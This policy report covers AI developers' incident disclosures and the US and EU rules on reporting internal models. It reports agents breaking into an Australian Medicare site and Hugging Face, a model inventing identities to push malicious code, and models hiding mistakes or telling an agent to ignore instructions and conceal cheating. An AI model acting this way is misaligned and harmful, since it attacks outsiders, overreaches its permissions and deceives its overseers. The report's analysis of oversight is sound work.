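### Slow to notice and slow to tell

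OpenAI handled the Australian case worse. During internal training and evaluation, it had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a government site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Australian officials found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack.

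Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament. Combined with the June 18 date of the breach, they divide the delay into three parts:

- **Noticing:** 55 days passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach.
- **Telling the agency:** another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the site.
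- **Telling the public:** another 13 days passed before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach.

If OpenAI had promptly sent the email on August 12, the agency would have heard after 55 days instead of 84, which would have cut the delay by only about a third. Avoiding the rest of the delay would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely in June.

Even OpenAI's notice to the agency did not work well. OpenAI emailed an address that was meant for security tips from the public and that the agency checked once a day. Staff read the email about 36 hours later. The agency took the site offline on September 15, after confirming the flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on September 19.

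Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But OpenAI was not solely responsible for the last 13 days of the delay. On September 18 the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A government that learns of an accident in confidence may have its own reasons to delay telling the public.

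On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The statement also disclosed activity at three other Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Much of that activity involved statistics that were already public. At one health agency, the agents had used an exposed access key, and OpenAI could not say how much of the information should have been accessible.

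Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he promised that OpenAI would immediately notify those affected and said it was reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

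### Who speaks first

Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki but chose not to disclose it. In the Reuters report, which CNA carried as *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, only after others had made it public.

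OpenAI's explanation for the wiki has some merit, since too many announcements could make people stop listening. But OpenAI alone decided which category the episode belonged to, and nobody outside the company could dispute that decision until a journalist discovered the episode.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic announced its own three breaches on July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident. The badly configured tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months late. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have announced the breaches as readily if OpenAI had not just taken most of the criticism.

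The best comparison is the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that had a similar accident. On July 28 it noticed data leaving one of its test systems. By August 4 it had reviewed 122 runs, found 10 in which agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, and published a report. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes how one Anthropic model invented online identities to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but he did not accept it. The institute admitted that its test design had partly enabled the behavior.

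That first report took seven days, and a fuller investigation followed on October 23. The institute has no investors to reassure, and it had a clear alarm to start from, so a company might reasonably need longer. But the institute showed that investigators don't have to fully understand an accident before they disclose it.

### OpenAI's new reporting rules

On September 16 OpenAI tried to make its disclosures more regular with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behavior that conflicts with a model's instructions, goals or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then investigate and decide whether the public should hear about it.

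OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that cases affecting outsiders go on this track, although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

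The firm deadlines therefore apply to the cases where outsiders have the least at stake. OpenAI published six examples with the framework but left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for at least five weeks. The risk of helping attackers can justify waiting to publish details, but not waiting to tell the victim. A fixed deadline for notifying victims privately and a separate, more flexible one for informing the public would work better.

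The six examples are still valuable, since outsiders probably could not have discovered most of them. In these examples, models hid mistakes from users and wrote instructions for later versions of themselves. One unreleased model told an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. OpenAI warned that the examples do not show how often such behavior occurs or cover its full range of severity. They show readers what to look for, but not whether the problem is getting better or worse.

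### What companies disclosed well

Some voluntary disclosures have been very good. Anthropic told software makers and the public what Mythos Preview could do before any comparable model was on sale. The disclosure brought Anthropic publicity, but it also gave people a useful warning of a danger.

OpenAI has also disclosed failures that nobody outside the company had noticed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that worked on long tasks inside the company and failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. This is close to what METR asked for in 2025, when it argued that internal use deserved as much attention as public release.

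The Hugging Face report is the most detailed account any developer has published of its own AI accident in this period. The 37-page report includes decisions that make OpenAI look bad, such as the advice not to stop the test in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and other news reports about the missed signals relied on what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

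Outside researchers reviewed part of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, so their review covered the attack but not the warnings in May and June or OpenAI's response after July 13.

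The arrangement was still more open than some of METR's earlier work. According to Planned Obsolescence, written by a METR researcher, only one employee knew the findings of METR's first exercise inside a company, and for three weeks he had to hide how it was going from his own manager. By autumn METR was also investigating the breaches at Anthropic.

On the four tests, the Hugging Face disclosure does well on detail, fairly well on speed once OpenAI knew, and less well on checking. The Medicare case fails on speed, and Australian investigators had to work out much of the detail themselves.

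### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also change what it has promised, as Anthropic did when it revised its safety policy before having to break it. In 2025 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, told the publication Transformer that companies would probably break their safety policies, "at least in spirit", if AI became very dangerous within a few years.

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

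In place of the firm promise, the new policy relies more on published plans and regular risk reports. The change is defensible because a company that would not stop while its rivals carried on is more honest if it says so, and because outsiders can at least criticise a risk report. But disclosure is a weaker safeguard than a pause, and METR found in May that the February risk report did not adequately support one of its main conclusions. Readers who relied on the old promise also had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

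Government testers' access proved just as easy to withdraw. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra shortly before.

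Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. A week earlier, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access quickly for partners at home and abroad, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a report by the Azerbaijani news outlet Minval Politika. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction. This is unconfirmed but plausible, because the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

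*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. Anthropic and the institute still published their investigations of the July accident together in October, but that work concerned a model the institute already had. To warn the public about a capability jump, the institute needs access to new models.

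### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed a way to make Anthropic's statements easier to check. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's.

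The White House Accord followed on September 29. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, and the companies still decide much of what the evaluator sees.

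By December Anthropic had partly kept its promise by naming Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two firms already had a joint business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone in this role should have no other significant business with the company under review. Accenture may do careful work, but if it embarrassed Anthropic, it would risk the joint business as well as the evaluation contract.

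METR's access at Anthropic is a better test of the idea. Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools, and encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). These are the most generous terms of any arrangement so far. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, and the table compares three of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

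| Evaluator | What it examines | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices, with access close to an employee's | METR's own assessments. Anthropic cannot block them but can ask for narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports after a four-month project. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because it dislikes a finding |
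| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good the company's tests for misalignment are | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models as they train | Some general findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's fourth agreement lets METR study misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and reward. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. None of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

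OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, which is plausible because the Accord commits it to much less than Altman had promised 17 days earlier. The agreements could also be a first step, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second project with broader access in early 2027. But after two months, only one of the two companies had given anyone outside it access comparable to an employee's.

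Permission to publish matters as much as access. Apollo cannot report what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious. METR has a similar right at Anthropic to describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified.

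METR's heavily redacted November report shows how much these terms can matter. Anthropic had said it might remove information such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, but it later defended the redactions on a much broader ground, saying the material was commercially sensitive.

There are also limits to what evaluators could learn even with perfect access. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR how hard it is to infer from test results how a model will behave outside the test settings. An agent can behave well in every test and still misbehave in a situation nobody thought to try. An evaluator who can read logs of real internal use and ask staff what surprised them may therefore learn more than one who only runs tests.

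That kind of work depends on employees who feel free to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but employees who are unsure may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator very little.

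## What must developers disclose by law, and what can they still keep private?

Some disclosures that AI companies used to make by choice are now required by law. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All four apply at least partly to models that a company uses only internally. But the three states require a public report on a particular model only when someone outside the company can use it, so a developer can still legally keep a breakthrough from the public by never releasing it.

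### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", the companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

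Illinois modelled its law, SB 315, largely on the other two (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but added a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates, and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* gives the fines.

The EU's AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models and adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply.

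| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | August 2, 2025 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each model by its release | The same, plus a list of registered developers | A safety framework, and a report on each model by its release | A summary of the training data |
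| What officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | The same, plus the company's owners and contacts | The same kinds of summary and report, plus a disclosure statement | A safety framework, a detailed report on each model placed on the market, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
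| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### When the public gets a report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York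 defines deployment the same way, and Illinois also calls for reports before deployment, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Under SB 53, a limited release is enough to trigger a report, but internal use is not. Anthropic therefore had no duty under that law to publish anything about Mythos Preview while only its staff were using the model. Project Glasswing probably counted as deployment, because its members used the model to repair their own software. They had access for weeks before the public announcement. A report may already have been due then, depending on whether they were mainly evaluating the model, which outsiders can't tell.

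Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they handle dangerous models, including ones they use only internally. If a company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can learn from this that the framework has changed, but not whether the company has a new model.

### What California's officials learn

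Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. In New York, the state's office must agree to the change.

SB 53 does not list what the summary must contain. A company doesn't have to name the model, give its test scores or attach the assessment itself.

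Catastrophic risk also has a narrow meaning. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model that doubles the pace of AI research might do none of these, and its developer could then leave the speed-up out of the summary unless the developer's own assessment had linked it to one of those dangers.

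The public does not see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law and which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report, but only about incidents. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but the internal-use summaries do not appear in that clause. New York's office can pass its summaries to other government bodies. From 2028 its yearly report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive material.

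### A model that Larch never releases

Suppose Larch, the fictional developer from earlier, has $20 billion in annual revenue and offices in California, New York, Illinois and Ireland. In March 2028, when all four sets of rules apply, Larch finds that its newest model doubles the pace of the company's research and can break into hospital networks without an expert's help. Staff in every office use the model daily, and Larch never gives it to anyone else.

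| Duty | Does it arise? | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the model in the three states | No | Nobody |
| Follow its own published safety framework | Yes | The public can read the framework but not what Larch found |
| Summarise its assessments of risk from internal use | Yes, normally within three months | A few officials in each state |
| Report a critical safety incident | Not for the jump alone | Nobody |
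| Register in New York and Illinois | Yes, but with facts about the company | Officials, and in New York the public, learn who the developer is |
| Undergo an audit in Illinois | Yes, once a year | The auditor, if the audit covers internal models |
| Send the EU a detailed report on the model | Disputed | Possibly the EU's AI Office |

If Larch filed its last summary the day before the discovery, officials might have to wait three months for the next one. Three months at triple the ordinary pace is about 11 points of progress on Epoch's index. The next summary would probably cover the hacking ability, since an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but it might not cover the faster research.

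SB 53 does not count a dangerous capability as a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified as a loss of control, although the rule on deception might have covered it.

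The EU's position is less clear. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. A model built into such a system counts as being on the market. They think this would cover most internal models in real operational use, though nobody has tested this interpretation. The Act exempts AI that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but they think this exemption should not protect a company that uses AI to build commercial products.

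Even so, they expect European officials to receive mainly Larch's general framework, because the Code requires the detailed report only for models being placed on the market. The Act also requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. If that duty also covers purely internal models, the Commission would learn of the model fairly early. Larch could weaken the whole argument by not giving its staff in Ireland access to the model.

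Larch may stay silent, but SB 53 forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. California could sue Larch for announcing that none of its models could carry out a serious cyberattack alone, but probably not for saying that it does not comment on unreleased models. The hospital, which needs about six months to prepare, hears nothing in either case, because neither California nor New York requires officials to warn it.

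### Why internal models slip through

Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, but the problems they describe also apply to much of the later legislation. They found three gaps and think these come from copying product-safety law, which assumes that a company finishes a product, has it checked and then sells it.

A framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither California nor New York defines "extensively". It is unclear whether ten researchers running a model all day would count as extensive use or ordinary development. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could start when staff rely on a model for important work or give it access to sensitive systems, but regulators would find that hard to verify. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, but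 it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company that trained a highly capable model but sold nothing and relied on investors' money would not be a large frontier developer, unless it had a high-revenue affiliate. It would not have to send California summaries of internal use, and the secrecy that makes it a concern would also help keep its revenue below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and could address this gap.

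Timing is another gap, because a company may train its internal model further every week, connect it to new tools and combine it with other models without ever reaching a release that would prompt a new assessment. Suppose Larch makes ten one-point improvements between two quarterly summaries. It could call each one minor, although together they would be a large jump. The EU's Code does better in principle, because companies are supposed to update their report when a change materially undermines the earlier safety argument, but they still decide when that has happened.

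Regulators still lack information about internal models. Customers and researchers notice when a public model behaves strangely, but nobody outside the company can observe an internal one. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents may not know which model to ask about. New York's register lists the companies officials should watch, but not what those companies have built.

Kwon and Casper propose that companies hand over the data behind their summaries and keep records that officials can audit. Nuclear regulators in the US already station inspectors inside plants, and drug companies send trial plans to the government before the trials begin. AI companies would be harder to inspect because their systems change so often.

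### Advice on making the rules work

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains how to write one report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code. The guide, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, advises a developer to write a new report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in the report that the model is safe to deploy. The report can usually concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model. The developer would give regulators, in confidence, details about threats its own staff might pose.

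Requiring a report for each major internal deployment would improve the timing, because officials would hear about a model like Mythos Preview regardless of when it was deployed. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement, and a company that files every 91 days has only a 46% chance of having a filing date within a given six weeks. But the guide is voluntary, and the developer still judges whether a model is substantially more capable.

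*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published on November 10, 2026, examines the choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected, so the law relies on companies to manage their own risks and show their evidence, and on government to verify it.

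So far California has trusted developers much more than it has checked them. Singer and colleagues say that the state must strengthen its system of evaluators, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. The last task is the most closely related to a capability jump. Their report draws on unusually close knowledge of the law and the companies. One author has since joined the California office that receives the summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Readers may want to keep the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI in mind when judging the report.

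### The position in Washington

According to CNA, no federal law in mid-September 2026 generally required developers to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities before they caused concrete harm. Congress does not appear to have changed this by early December.

Securities law requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. This rule covers Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not privately held developers. It applies to incidents rather than abilities, so Larch's discovery would not trigger it even if Larch were publicly traded. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, but it has no general rule requiring companies to report what their models can do.

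The White House has asked for early access instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an executive order under which national security officials use a classified test to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. Participating developers are then supposed to let the government use those models for up to 30 days before release. Because this period is tied to release, it doesn't cover models that a company never intends to release.

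Members of Congress have proposed several ways to go further. The table shows how much each would tell officials about Larch's unreleased model.

| Proposal | What would prompt disclosure | Would officials hear about Larch's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A request from the Department of Energy | Only if the department knew to ask |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | A new release, or a substantial change to an existing model | Probably not |
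| House bill on foundation models | Commercial deployment | Probably not |
| Trahan–Obernolte draft | Audits and incidents | Perhaps, through an audit |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | A request from the commerce secretary, or a government audit | Perhaps |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal monitoring of AI that develops later models | Perhaps |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Every quarter, and any material change in AI R&D automation | Yes |

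The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, gives officials the widest power to demand evidence, including a model's code and weights. But Kwon and Casper found that its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company that keeps its model in its own custody could therefore ignore the act for years without giving officials any reason to investigate.

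The AI Systems Transparency Act would have the FTC enforce disclosures about data collection, user safeguards and protections against misuse, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* and Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a House bill that asks for details of a foundation model's training data, computing power and precautions before a company sells it. Both bills would help customers more than people trying to anticipate a jump in AI capabilities.

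Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care, which would require companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask for proof and send government auditors to test products. President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so he might not sign a bill.

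Two other proposals deal directly with AI that builds AI. One, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. MeriTalk reported on the bill at the end of August in *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026).

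*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to file reports with the government each quarter and whenever AI R&D automation changed materially. In October the group proposed a framework requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The blueprint's rule on material changes fits Larch's case best, because the duty to report would arise from the faster research itself and not from a release or an accident. The rule would still need a numerical threshold for "material", such as a 25% rise in the pace of research since the last filing, or companies would argue about what counts.

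Federal law could also reduce what officials learn. The draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The Senate talks included a narrower override. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing the quarterly summaries, American officials would lose their only regular mandatory reports on internal models.

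### Who would catch a company that hid a jump?

An employee is the person most likely to reveal a hidden model. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

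SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed the jump while training the model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and Larch might not have broken any law. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, not those made to journalists, hospitals or outside evaluators such as METR. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but New York's act does not.

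Audits could find what employees do not report. An auditor with the right access could compare a quarterly summary with the test results behind it, or check how many staff really use a model. But audits need agreed methods and qualified people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on tests, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Illinois at least allows about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audit duties. Under the August blueprint, government would accredit the auditors and assign some of the audits, which would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires a business partner to audit it.

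In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Officials would then hear about a model like Larch's before the company's staff relied on it, provided the company admitted that it had reached the internal deployment stage.

Officials can also compare what a company tells different audiences. Suppose Larch tells investors that AI has doubled the pace of its research, tells California that its internal models have changed little, and tells newspapers that progress is steady. Any one of these statements might pass unnoticed, but together they would be good grounds for an investigation. But investors and state officials receive their versions in confidence, and nobody has the job of reading both. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted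 versions of their published documents for five years, which would help a later court case.

Comparing public and private statements works less well on careful companies. For example, Anthropic's public and private estimates of its own speed-up in August were consistent, so an investigator would have found no lie.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of Larch's revenue, while the EU's maximum equals 11 days. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, a ban on outside releases until the company's internal use complies, or personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. These penalties would deter a company only if it thought it might get caught.

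California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the other two state laws have not yet taken effect. The lack of fines there may mean that companies are complying, or that officials cannot detect violations.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Companies object most often that disclosure will expose their trade secrets. Kwon and Casper accept that models, training methods and tests are expensive to develop, and that a government office could leak them. California lets companies redact what they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and it keeps the internal-use summaries confidential. Banks, drug makers and nuclear plants have long given regulators sensitive information under similar protections. These protections answer the objection to confidential reports fairly well, but they do not help the public judge whether a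 particular redaction was reasonable.

Security is a harder problem, because an office with reports from every leading developer would attract spies, and an emergency agency may not be used to guarding that kind of material. The current summaries probably contain too little detail to be worth much to a thief. If legislators demanded the test data behind them, the reports would become more useful to both regulators and thieves. One solution is to leave the most sensitive records at the company and let officials read them there.

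The paperwork burden is a weaker objection. Under SB 53, a company's existing system card counts as its transparency report if it contains the required information, and the three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write four summaries a year. Reports for every internal update would cost much more, and officials might miss important information among so many pages.

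Rules could also delay releases. If the duties begin only when a model goes on sale, a company can avoid them by waiting, which widens the gap between the AI it uses internally and what the public can use. Government review can have the same effect. If the developer kept using the model and making progress during the 30 days of early access, the gap could grow by another 1.2 points at the ordinary pace, or 3.7 points at triple that pace. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases without specifying why. If the duties began with internal use, a company would gain nothing by postponing release, but government review could still widen the gap unless the government also limited its review time.

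The last worry is that compliance costs protect large companies from new competitors. The state laws reduce this risk by exempting smaller developers from most duties, but a small company might make the next breakthrough. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would help. It would cover a startup that spends $1 billion on a training run, which could easily afford to produce a quarterly summary, and a university laboratory could remain exempt.
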